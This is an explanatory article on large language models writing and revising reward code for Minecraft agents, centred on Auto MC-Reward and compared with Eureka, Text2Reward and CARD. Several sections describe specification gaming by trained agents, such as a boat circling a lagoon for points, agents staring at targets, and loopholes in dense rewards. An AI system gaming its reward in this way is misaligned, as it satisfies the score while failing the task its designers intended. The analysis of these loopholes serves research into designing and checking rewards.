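# Language models writing and revising reward code for Minecraft agents

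## Why do Minecraft agents need reward functions that someone has to write?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. A second program, the reward function, computes the scores, and training adjusts the agent to earn higher ones. Many arcade games already keep score. Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and fight in a world made of blocks, has no score to maximise and no fixed storyline (Fan, Wang and colleagues, *MineDojo*, 2022). A researcher who wants an agent to find diamonds there therefore has to write the reward function. Since 2023, some researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write it instead. The main Minecraft example is *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model writes the reward function and then rewrites it after reviewing how the trained agent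 behaved.

The vocabulary is small. An *agent* is the program under training, and its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. One round of observing and acting is a *step*. An *episode* is a run of steps from a starting point to success, death or a time limit, and a *trajectory* is the record of one such attempt: actions, positions, observations and outcome. After each step a reward function returns a number, and the goal, in the standard statement that Murphy (2024) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the policy with the highest expected sum of those numbers. Most systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the *return* from a given step is

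G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and that distant rewards carry more weight as γ approaches 1. *Reward code* is a reward function written as an ordinary program that someone can open and read.

### When success is too rare to learn from

The simplest reward code returns 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, perhaps with a penalty for dying. With this *sparse reward*, the agent can score only by completing the task, but it struggles to learn when success is rare. Both Minecraft teams used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it led to a better return than expected and less likely when it led to a worse one. If a thousand episodes all return zero, no action did better than any other, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring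 one.

An agent rewarded only for completing a Minecraft task receives zero reward for long stretches. In the diamond search that Li and colleagues set up, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has 60,000 steps to get a diamond in view and less than two blocks away. Diamonds are rare, and many attempts end in lava. In their tree task, the agent has 2,000 steps to come within one block of a tree, on a plain with hardly any trees. Discounting makes learning harder still. At γ = 0.99, the value both teams used, a reward 100 steps ahead is reduced to about 37% of its original size and a reward 1,000 steps ahead to about 0.004%, so even when the agent finds a diamond by luck, the reward does little to reinforce the choice of tunnel that led to it.

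Fan and colleagues measured the effect on easier tasks. In one, they gave the agent an empty bucket and placed it near a cow to milk, with a sheep and a pig as distractors. Agents trained with only the sparse reward never milked the cow or sheared a sheep in testing, and they succeeded in 0.3% of episodes when hunting a cow or a sheep. With a hand-written reward that also rewarded progress, success rates on these four tasks were between 42% and 63%, though results varied widely between training runs. Agents with the sparse reward alone succeeded 48% of the time at fighting a spider, probably because a hostile spider comes to the agent, which then succeeds by accident often enough to start learning.

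Starting with a competent agent doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues first trained an *imitation policy*, an agent that copies recorded play, on about 153 hours of Minecraft, then applied reinforcement learning with the sparse reward. The agent's success rate at finding a diamond fell from 38.9% to 0.5%. In videos, the researchers saw it stuck with its head tilted up, unable to break the blocks around it and so unable to move.

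The usual remedy is a *dense reward*, which gives the agent small rewards at many steps along the way, but someone has to decide what to reward.

### What a reward writer has to work with

MineDojo, the platform that Fan and colleagues built on top of the game, shows how much work that decision takes. Each of its 1,581 "programmatic" tasks has a goal in English, a set of starting conditions and a test that reads the state of the world and returns 1 or 0. A dense reward is an optional extra. The team supplied one for only a small subset of tasks, because careful dense rewards cost so much to make. This is the one for milking a cow:

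reward = 10 × max(closest distance before − closest distance now, 0) + 200 × (1 if the agent has collected milk, otherwise 0)

"Closest distance" means the nearest the agent has come to the cow at any point in the episode. If the code rewarded every step towards the cow and did not penalize steps away, an agent could get a higher total reward by moving back and forth for the whole episode than by walking up and using the bucket. As written, the approach rewards for a cow twelve blocks away can never add up to more than 120, while the reward for getting the milk is 200. The reward for hunting was harder to design because a cow runs away after it is hit. The researchers gave a reward of 5 for each valid hit, cut the weight on approach from 10 to 1, and reset the closest distance after every hit so that the agent would be rewarded for chasing the cow again.

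The distance in these formulas comes from information the agent never receives. A MineDojo agent sees mainly screen images and gets readings of its health, inventory, position and the blocks immediately around it. The platform can also return the true type of every block in view, through a simulated laser sensor. Fan and colleagues treat this sensor as privileged information that reward writers may use but the benchmark rules exclude. Li and colleagues similarly give their diamond-mining agent screen images and its coordinates, while the reward code gets a record of each step. The record lists the types of block in view and the distance and angle to the nearest block of each type, for both the current step and the previous one. It also includes the agent's health, the changes to its inventory and every position it has occupied so far.

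A program can do arithmetic on such a record in a way that it cannot on raw pixels. But the record omits blocks outside the field of view, so the code cannot tell whether a danger has gone or the agent has turned away from it, unless it stored the earlier sighting. For some goals, the record contains nothing the code can use to check them. Fan and colleagues had no programmed test for "find an ocean", because the simulator does not store the locations of oceans in a randomly generated world and a block-by-block search would take too much computation. Another 1,560 tasks in their collection, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no straightforward test of success.

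### Rewards that need no author

Some dense rewards don't have to be written by hand. Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching new parts of the environment, and self-imitation methods reward it for repeating its own past actions that led to high reward. MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues released with MineDojo, scores how well the last 16 frames of the agent's screen match a sentence such as "milk a cow". They trained it on 640,000 short video clips of narrated YouTube play, each paired with its transcript. It therefore works for goals that no program can test. On eight tasks that also had hand-written rewards, the team found no statistically significant difference in success between agents trained with MineCLIP and agents trained with the hand-written rewards.

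MineCLIP's raw score also had a flaw. When the target was a fixed object, such as a portal, agents would stare at it without moving closer, because a good view from a distance matched "find a nether portal" just as well and was rewarded at every step. Fan and colleagues responded by rewarding only the change in the score from one step to the next, so that staring brought no reward. This worked badly for animals, which move about. Agents that hunted a cow successfully in 83.5% of episodes under a version of the raw score never succeeded under the new one, and the team kept the two formulas for different kinds of task.

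Both formulas apply a line of arithmetic to the output of a network with 150 million parameters. Nobody could find and delete whatever in that network rewarded staring. Li and colleagues make this case for code, arguing that learned rewards produce values in a "black-box manner", which people cannot interpret or improve in the light of the agent's experience. In reward code, a person or a language model can read the line that rewards movement and change it without touching the rest. Code also takes little compute to run, whereas MineCLIP has to compare images with text throughout training, a computational burden that Li and colleagues called unacceptable.

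Someone can read a line of code and still miss what is wrong with it. The cow formula looks sensible with "closest distance so far", and at a glance it looks just as sensible with "current distance".

### Scoring well and doing the job

With dense reward code, the training reward can differ from the success criterion. The *training reward* is the number that the code returns and that training maximises. The *success criterion* is the environment's own test of whether the agent did the task. Under a purely sparse reward the two coincide, so the agent stuck with its head tilted up had failed to learn rather than found an exploit. Once the code also rewards approach, movement or survival, an agent can earn those rewards without ever finishing the task. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning training reward by behaviour that does not serve the intended task. Krakovna,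 Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had gathered around 60 examples, define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A *loophole* is a feature of the reward code that lets such behaviour earn reward, whether or not any agent has found it yet.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20%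 higher than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to badly designed *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". The designer of a potential-based scheme assigns a value to every situation, and the agent's reward for moving between situations is the change in that value, with a small correction for discounting. Going in a circle then gains nothing overall, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. The boat, by contrast, could earn reward from the same targets on every lap. MineCLIP's change-in-score formula is nearly potential-based. The cow formula has similar protection because it never rewards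 the agent twice for covering the same ground, at least until a sword hit resets the count.

Such care closes particular loopholes, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) shows why it is hard to write a reward with none. The paper calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward can't teach an agent anything. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the comparison is restricted to a finite set of policies. A reward writer can therefore hope at best for code that works for the policies training is likely to reach. Those policies change as learning algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm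 may find an intricate exploit of a slight mistake that a poorer one would miss, so reward code that worked with one agent may fail with a better one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for when gaming the reward becomes serious. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in reward does worse on the true reward than some base policy. This suits Minecraft agents because they often begin as imitation policies, which can serve as the base policy. However, the test is coarse, because an agent can spend half its time on a loophole and still beat a mediocre base policy.

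The success criterion has faults too. Li and colleagues watched their imitation policy on a task of approaching cows and judged that most of its successes were luck, with no sign of deliberate approach. But the criterion stays fixed while the reward code changes, so it is the measure to check against. A language model rewriting reward code could raise the training reward just by giving reward for whatever the agent already does. Only the success criterion, or someone watching the agent, can show whether the agent has got better at finding diamonds.

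## How does a language model write and revise reward code for a Minecraft agent?

Auto MC-Reward uses a single language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, in three roles. As the *Reward Designer*, GPT-4 writes the reward code. As the *Reward Critic*, it reads the code and looks for mistakes before any training takes place. As the *Trajectory Analyzer*, it reads records of the trained agent's failures and suggests what to change. Li and colleagues join the three roles in a *revision loop*, and one round has five steps:

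1. The Designer receives a description of the task and some facts about the game, and writes a reward function in Python.
2. The Critic approves the code or returns it with a criticism. After a rejection the Designer rewrites the code and the Critic reads it again, up to a limit of three reviews.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with the code. If the code crashes, the Designer receives Python's error message (a "traceback") and corrects the fault.
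4. The trained agent attempts the task, and the Analyzer reads the records of its failed attempts.
5. The Designer receives the Analyzer's advice along with the current code, and writes the version for the next round.

A round of Auto MC-Reward takes three to eight calls to GPT-4, plus one for each crash. Some earlier systems repeatedly asked a language model for the reward itself during training, which takes a lot of computing power. In Auto MC-Reward, the model writes a short program that scores every step, so Li and colleagues call the cost of running GPT-4 negligible. They also tried several other language models on a single case, an agent that had died in lava, to see whether each would identify the cause and add a penalty for it. Mistral Medium, which they describe as a small model, did better than GPT-4.

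### What goes into the prompt

The Designer's prompt describes GPT-4 as a proficient Minecraft player and then sets out the task. For the diamond search, it includes the success criterion and the starting point, which is the level where diamonds are most common. The objective is to find and approach a diamond without dying, and the suggested procedure is to explore horizontally, face a diamond and walk up to it.

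In Minecraft, a block is one metre long. In one step the agent can move 0.2 metres or turn 15 degrees, and it sees 35 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up and down. To break a block, it typically has to stand still and attack for 60 steps in a row.

Li and colleagues wanted a method that would work for other tasks, so they left strategic advice, such as avoiding lava or exploring in a particular pattern, out of the task description. When they moved the system to MiniGrid, a much simpler grid world, they changed only the game facts, the task description and the list of inputs. But some hints remain in the Minecraft prompts. The list of common blocks includes lava, the diamond objective mentions death, and the tree task includes a warning that trees are sparse and the agent may have to walk a long way. GPT-4 had presumably also learned about lava from the many texts about Minecraft in its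 training data.

The prompt then lists everything the reward function can use:

| Input | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Blocks in view now | Distance and angles to the nearest block of each visible type |
| Blocks in view one step ago | The same, for the previous step |
| Inventory change | Items gained or lost since the previous step |
| Health | A number from 0 (dead) to 10 |
| Past positions | The agent's coordinates and viewing direction at every step so far |
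| Memory | A dictionary, empty at the start, in which the code can store anything it will need later |

This list doesn't include the agent's action, so the code has to infer what the agent did from the effects. Breaking a block takes 60 steps, and for most of them a mining agent has the same position and inventory as an agent doing nothing, so a rule that penalized standing still would also penalize mining. For a task in which the agent has to kill a cow, the researchers added two more inputs, the damage the agent has dealt and the number of creatures of each kind it has killed.

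The reward function runs afresh at each step, so it needs the memory dictionary to keep values from earlier steps. For example, the function receives only the agent's current health, so to penalize an injury it has to store that value and compare it with the value at the next step. Li and colleagues also saw GPT-4 use the memory in the tree task, where the code recorded the distance to a tree at each step so that it could reward the agent for getting closer.

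### A first draft for the diamond search

The Designer has to begin its code with comments that set out its "thoughts", such as ways the agent might fail and how the reward should deal with them. This borrows from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Critic later compares the comments with the code, and in the next round they give the Designer a record of what each line was for.

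Li and colleagues print one complete exchange for the diamond search. GPT-4's opening comments say that the agent should earn reward for getting closer to the diamond and lose reward for moving away or getting hurt, with a large reward for reaching the diamond and a large penalty for dying. The code has two halves. In plain English, the dense half reads:

- If a diamond is in view now and was in view on the previous step, add 1 if it is closer than before and subtract 1 if it is further away.
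- If the agent's health has fallen since the previous step, subtract 1.

The sparse half reads:

- If a diamond is less than one metre away, add 100.
- If the agent's health is 0, subtract 100.

The Critic, which mainly checks the code against its own comments, the required format and the game facts, rejected this draft. The code compared the agent's current health with a stored value, but the memory starts empty, so the program would have crashed on the first step. The Designer added a line to check that the value existed, and the Critic approved the new version.

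If the Critic had missed this mistake, Python would have raised an error as soon as training began. Li and colleagues mention other errors of this kind that may appear only when the code runs, such as requesting an item beyond the end of a list. Python raises no error when code runs smoothly but rewards the wrong thing. The number of reviews is also limited, so if the Critic rejects the code a third time, the Designer rewrites it once more and that version goes to training without review.

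The approved draft gives little guidance to an agent that has not yet seen a diamond. Stone hides most of the ore underground, and until a diamond comes into view, the dense part of the reward depends only on injuries. An agent digging an empty tunnel therefore earns 0 at almost every step, much as it would with a purely sparse reward.

### Why GPT-4 doesn't set the size of the reward

The values 100 and −100 in the draft look important, but the agent never receives them. Auto MC-Reward keeps only the sign of each half and applies a fixed formula, the *sign rule*:

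reward = sign(sparse) × 1 + sign(dense) × 0.1

The sign of a number is 1 if the number is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. This leaves nine possible rewards:

| | Dense half positive | Dense half zero | Dense half negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparse half positive** | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Sparse half zero** | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Sparse half negative** | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

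Li and colleagues wanted to keep the rewards within a reasonable range and use the model mainly to choose which situations to cover, since they regarded adjusting the numbers as trivial. This approach makes sense because a model that has no results from the agent's training has little basis for choosing between a penalty of 3 and 30, and a badly chosen number could outweigh the rest of the reward.

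The drawback is that the code can no longer reflect how much something matters. If nothing else in the dense half applies, a penalty of 2 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the agent loses as much reward for a scratch as for a serious burn. Similarly, any step that brings the agent closer to a diamond earns 0.1, however short it is, so an agent that takes half-length steps earns twice as much on the way as one that walks normally.

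Sizes still matter within each half, because the code adds up the terms before the rule takes the sign. Suppose the dense half adds 1 for approaching a diamond and subtracts 1 for some danger. When both apply, they cancel and the agent receives nothing. If the penalty is 2, the total is −1 and the agent loses 0.1 even though it is approaching the diamond. In later revisions, the Designer is prompted to consider rebalancing its rewards and penalties. Under the sign rule, this can only change whether the total is positive, negative or zero when such terms conflict.

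Ten to one may seem a safe margin between reaching the goal and making progress towards it, but the agent can reach the goal only once and may earn dense reward thousands of times. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, an endless stream of 0.1 is worth

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10

which is ten times the reward for reaching the diamond. Eleven steps of dense reward are enough to overtake it. Penalties have the same problem in reverse. An agent that expects to lose 0.1 at every step from now on stands to lose up to 10 by staying alive, and only about 1 by dying. Unlike MineDojo's reward for milking a cow, the sign rule sets no limit on what the agent can earn along the way, so whether an agent can keep collecting dense reward depends on the code GPT-4 writes.

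The first diamond draft has a loophole that could, in theory, let an agent repeatedly earn reward for approaching a diamond without reaching it. The code compares distances only when a diamond is in view on two consecutive steps. An agent could walk towards a diamond, earning 0.1 a step, turn round before reaching it, walk away without a penalty because the diamond is out of view, and then turn back and approach it again.

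A more basic fault is that the last line of the printed draft swaps the two weights, so a step towards a diamond earns 1 and reaching the diamond adds only 0.1. The draft also gives the goal reward only at less than one metre, while the success criterion is two metres, so an agent could complete the task without earning that reward. The Critic approved the code with both mistakes. The finished diamond reward, which Li and colleagues print separately, has the right weights and distance.

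### Training an agent on the code

Training starts from the imitation policy, a neural network trained to copy the actions in 153 hours of recorded play. The recordings came from GITM (Ghost in the Minecraft), an earlier agent in which a language model makes the plans and hand-written scripts carry them out. Li and colleagues had GITM repeat the diamond-mining task and recorded its observations and actions. Unlike the network, GITM can directly read the types of the blocks around it.

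To save time, they started the network from the weights of VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022). The resulting policy could walk, turn, dig and attack. It had been trained to collect logs, stone, iron ore and diamonds, but not to approach a cow.

The system then adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimisation for 256,000 frames. To keep rewards on a similar scale across tasks, it divides each reward by a running average of the size of recent returns whenever that average is above 1. This doesn't change the ratio between goal rewards and dense rewards, so it doesn't help with the problem above.

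A run of 256,000 frames is very little training by the standards of the field. It amounts to about three and a half hours of play at 20 frames a second, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* used roughly 55,000 times as many frames to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe. A diamond search can last 60,000 steps, so at one frame per step the run has room for only four full-length searches, or more if some end early. The agent can't find many diamonds in that time, so it has to learn mostly from the dense half of the reward code, which is also easier to exploit.

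### Holding the agent close to the imitation policy

The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy:

penalty = 0.125 × KL(imitation policy, current policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the imitation policy takes action *a* with probability *p(a)* and the current policy takes it with probability *q(a)*, the divergence in that situation is

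KL = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) ÷ q(a))

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when the two policies agree. It becomes very large when the current policy has almost given up an action that the imitation policy often takes.

Li and colleagues took this penalty from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, which rewarded its agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent trained with the penalty made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. The agent trained without it got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. While learning to chop wood, it probably forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn it any reward. Each condition was tested with only one training run because more would have cost too much.

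The penalty also gives some protection against specification gaming. An exploit that requires the agent to behave very differently from the recorded play must earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The CoastRunners agent that drove its boat in circles around a lagoon might have been less likely to do so if its training had kept it close to recordings of people finishing the race.

The penalty protects against some exploits better than others. Suppose the imitation policy turns left half the time and right half the time in some situation. An agent that turned left 99% of the time there would have a divergence of about 1.6 and a penalty of 0.2. If the imitation policy instead takes some action only 1% of the time and the agent starts taking it half the time, the divergence is about 0.64 and the penalty about 0.08. The penalty is larger when the agent almost stops taking a common action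 than when it starts taking a rare one, so the formula is better at preserving skills than at preventing strange behaviour.

An exploit may involve only ordinary actions. An agent can walk up and down the same tunnel using the steps and turns it learned from GITM. The penalty compares the two policies one step at a time, but slight changes in how often the agent turns can take it somewhere quite different over a thousand steps.

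The penalty for departing from the imitation policy can't be too strong, because it discourages every change, including the ones the researchers want. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that a high setting stopped the agent from properly optimising its reward, while a low one failed to prevent forgetting. If the imitation policy often dies in lava, the penalty must be weak enough to let the agent learn to avoid it, but that also leaves the agent room to exploit a loophole in the reward.

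The penalty also did not reliably preserve skills in Auto MC-Reward. Li and colleagues say they used it in all their experiments, which would include the sparse-reward run that left the agent stuck with its head tilted up.

### From failed attempts to new code

After training, the agent tries the task again, and the system sends the Analyzer the agent's success rate and the last moments of several failed attempts. In the printed exchange, one of these attempts ended in lava. The Analyzer wrote that the agent had done nothing to get away and recommended training it to detect and avoid dangerous blocks. The Designer kept the existing code and added a line to its dense half that subtracts 1 whenever lava is in view. The Critic approved the revised code for the next round of training.

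The Analyzer reviews the agent's failed attempts without seeing the reward code, then gives the Designer a short piece of advice in English. The Designer never sees the attempts, so this advice is all it learns about the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues divided the work this way so that neither role would have to deal with the other's material. If the Analyzer reports that the agent died in lava, the Designer has to work out whether the reward code encouraged the agent to go there or merely failed to discourage it.

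Every round starts training from the same imitation policy, so bad habits learned under an old reward don't carry over. Any useful skills learned under that reward are also lost, and the agent has to relearn them under the new reward. This makes the effect of a revision easier to see, because agents in successive rounds differ mainly in the reward that trained them.

The algorithm makes little use of that advantage. At each revision, the Designer receives the current code and the latest advice, but not earlier versions or a record of how well they worked. The reason for an earlier fix is available only if it is still in the code's comments, and the Designer may rewrite the whole program. The algorithm doesn't compare the new agent's success rate with the previous one's or restore the old code if the rate falls. After the final round, it returns the last reward code and agent, even if an earlier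 pair did better.

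## How do other reward-writing systems judge and revise their drafts?

After each round of training, Auto MC-Reward gives its Reward Designer a short piece of advice in English. Most other systems that use a language model to write reward code train simulated robots, and they give the model different feedback. Depending on the system, the model may receive training statistics, comments from someone who has watched the agent, or a comparison between successful and failed attempts. The type of feedback matters because a success rate of zero shows that a draft failed but not which line was at fault.

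### A score and a record of every term

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system, uses GPT-4 to write rewards for tasks such as making a four-legged robot run or a robotic hand turn an object. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. A script extracts this code, which contains the quantities a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip. The rest of the prompt is general advice on writing reward code, with no hints about the task and no example rewards.

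Each round of the search has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently, all from the same prompt.
2. Reinforcement learning trains one agent on each function that runs without crashing.
3. A *fitness function*, Eureka's name for the task score, rates each trained agent.
4. GPT-4 receives the best of the 16 functions with a report on how training went, and uses them to write the next 16.

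Eureka writes 16 reward functions per round for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, so Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions per task. Writing 16 at a time makes it unlikely that every draft in a round will crash. If each draft had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. In every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 drafts ran.

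If A(R) is the agent that training produces from reward code R, and F is the fitness function, Eureka looks for the R with the highest

F(A(R))

Eureka's fitness function serves as the success criterion. For opening a cabinet, it returns 1 if the door has moved far enough and 0 otherwise, and for a running robot it measures progress. The agent never trains on this number, and GPT-4 sees the scores but not the formula. Ranking drafts by score can make up for a bad task description. Eureka's prompt for the DoorCloseInward task included the official description, which says that a closed door has to be opened. A draft that trains the robot to do the wrong thing with the door should still rank below one that trains it to do the right thing.

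Ma and colleagues call the report in step 4 *reward reflection*. Each reward function must return its separate terms and their total. Eureka records the value of every term at regular intervals during training, along with the fitness score and episode length. The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting these numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or delete any term that barely changes, because training is having no effect on that term, and bring any term that is much larger than the others back into range.

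In one exchange about a running humanoid, the reward term for keeping the torso high stayed at about 3.3 throughout training, while the term for speed climbed above 200. GPT-4 identified the flat term, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

These statistics don't show what the robot did, and they don't show whether a line of code does what GPT-4 intended. In another exchange, a robotic hand had to turn an object to a series of target positions. GPT-4 judged the existing reward for rotation to be mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The printed code computes it as

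penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) if the speed is above 5, otherwise 0

This is close to the opposite of what GPT-4 described. At a speed of 5.1 the penalty is 0.37, but at 6 it is only 0.00005, so the agent loses almost nothing by spinning the object much too fast. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The rise may have been luck, since Eureka trains each draft only once during the search, or the new term may have helped for some other reason. Auto MC-Reward's Reward Critic, which compares code with its comments, might have caught the mistake, but Eureka has no code review and keeps whichever draft scores best.

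The researchers tested how much reward reflection and revision contributed. When they gave the language model only the fitness score, without the values of the separate reward terms, the average normalised score on the simpler of their two sets of tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was largest for robots with many moving parts. They also tried generating 32 first drafts with no revisions, which gave worse results than 16 drafts followed by 16 revisions.

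### How good were Eureka's rewards?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 types of robot, using the gpt-4-0314 version of GPT-4. Nine tasks came from IsaacGym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, and 20 came from Dexterity, a collection of tasks for two robotic hands. For comparison, they used the dense rewards that the researchers who designed the tasks had written. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward and averaged their fitness scores. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

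The 83% appears to count ties as wins. In the detailed results, Eureka matches or beats the experts on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

The 52% depends on how the researchers put different tasks on one scale:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) ÷ |expert − sparse|

Each name stands for the fitness that agents reached with that reward, so a score of 1 means that Eureka matched the expert. Scores on some tasks were much higher, and one reward for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited the score on each task to between 0 and 3 so that such results would not dominate the average.

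The comparison with experts wasn't entirely even. Eureka's reward was the best of up to 400 candidates, while each task had only one expert reward. The researchers also used the same fitness function to select Eureka's reward and to measure the final result. On the other hand, the benchmarks' developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the expert rewards.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, later ran Eureka with another language model, Qwen3-Max, as a baseline for their own system. Eureka's average normalised score on six IsaacGym tasks was 1.46. Its reward beat the expert's on four tasks and did worse on two. The cabinet task raised the average with a score of 3.1, and the other five tasks average about 1.13. These results support the claim that Eureka can write rewards as good as an expert's, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which tasks are averaged.

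Eureka's rewards could be good without resembling the experts'. Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's and the experts' rewards for the same training steps and found mostly weak correlations. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's reward. A reviewer who judged new code by its resemblance to the expert's would have rejected one of Eureka's most successful drafts.

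Eureka can also start from an expert reward instead of a first draft by GPT-4. The researchers tried this on some Dexterity tasks, and the result was better than both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

### Comments from people who watch the agent

Nobody has a formula for a natural running style. For goals like this, Ma and colleagues replaced the training statistics with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one draft per round instead of 16, and the person described what was wrong with the result. They printed a full dialogue about a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible:

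| The person's comment | GPT-4's revision |
|---|---|
| The agent moves forward in squat jumps | Rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground |
| It alternates its legs, but walks like a duck with its torso very low | A larger reward for an upright torso, a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height |
| It hops forward on one foot | Penalties for uneven use of the legs and for turning too fast, but no penalty for a low torso and no reward for height |
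| The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | The penalty is back |

Each correction changed the gait, but after two of them the new gait was also odd, perhaps partly because the code measured gait crudely. The term for "alternating" legs rewards the difference between two joint readings at a single step, so an agent can earn that reward by holding one pose.

Ma and colleagues say they kept the comments colloquial so that people could give them without expertise. That is true of the first three, but to make the fourth, the person had to compare two versions of the code and notice a missing line. The same revision also removed the reward for height, and neither the person nor GPT-4 restored it.

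Twenty students not involved in the research then compared videos of the final agent and the best agent from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. The fitness function measured only speed, so it would have ranked the ordinary Eureka agent higher.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) revises reward code mainly through human comments. After training, a user watches videos of the agent and says what to change, without seeing the code. In one test, a robot arm had to place one cube on top of another and let go. When GPT-4 wrote its first draft with an expert reward from another task as an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Drafts written without an example improved less, so the comments did not fully make up for the missing example.

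The researchers also asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, which it can do on its belly or its back. GPT-4 rewrote the code after a user's comment specified which position was right. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments in these experiments themselves, so the results don't show how well someone unfamiliar with the system would do.

Text2Reward can also work without comments on its drafts, and the rewards it wrote this way matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. There was no expert reward for six other movements, such as a backflip, so the researchers watched 100 attempts at each and judged 94% to 100% of them successful, depending on the movement.

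Eureka's main loop produced the results on the 29 tasks without anyone commenting on the agents, though human comments can be added. Text2Reward can write rewards without a person, but needs one to revise them according to how the agent behaved. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong about Eureka's main loop when they distinguish Auto MC-Reward from Text2Reward and Eureka partly by saying that both "rely on human feedback".

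Eureka also depends on people to write the fitness function. Auto MC-Reward has a similar requirement, because its Trajectory Analyzer reviews failed attempts and something has to tell failure from success.

Li and colleagues also say that both systems need complete environment code or a complete description. However, Eureka's script uses only an extract of the code. When no source code is available, Ma and colleagues suggest supplying the relevant variables through a programming interface. Auto MC-Reward's own prompt lists similar inputs.

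### Comparing successful and failed attempts

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) present CARD, a system designed to revise reward code without human comments or the computation that Eureka's search requires. A language model writes the code, and an ordinary program prepares the feedback. After training, the program sends the model statistics much like Eureka's. It also selects the attempts that earned the most and the least training reward, and reports the reward terms, the robot's observations and the success or failure of each.

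CARD's writer receives these records directly, unlike Auto MC-Reward's Designer. If the attempt with the highest training reward had failed at the task, the feedback would show it.

CARD also tests revised code before training a new agent on it. The program takes attempts by earlier agents and recalculates their rewards under the new code, since good code ought to rate the successes above the failures. For an attempt that lasted T steps, the printed formula is

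score = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) ÷ T

Under the strict test, the code passes if every success scores higher than every failure. In practice, CARD requires the successes to outrank the failures with an accuracy of 80%. If the code falls short, CARD skips the training run and sends the comparison to the model for another try.

Sun and colleagues divide by T because successful attempts often end early, which gives a long failure more time to accumulate reward. However, the agent trains on the total. Suppose that a reward function simply returns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99:

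| Attempt | Total the agent earns | CARD's score |
|---|---|---|
| Success after 50 steps | 39.5 | 0.79 |
| Failure after 500 steps | 99.3 | 0.20 |

The function passes CARD's test, but an agent would get more reward by failing the task. A language model is unlikely to write a function this crude, but the same problem can arise whenever reward code keeps rewarding an agent for behaviour it can continue indefinitely.

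The test also covers only what earlier agents did. If a revision adds a loophole that none of them exploited, the revised reward may still rank the old attempts correctly, and the loophole will go unnoticed until the next agent finds it.

Even so, the comparison was useful. In a task where a robot had to unlock a door, the first draft had no reward for finishing, and its terms for turning the lock were only placeholder comments. The first revision added a reward for rotation, which did not change the success rate. After feedback that successful attempts should earn more than failures, the model deleted the rotation term and added a reward of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate increased significantly.

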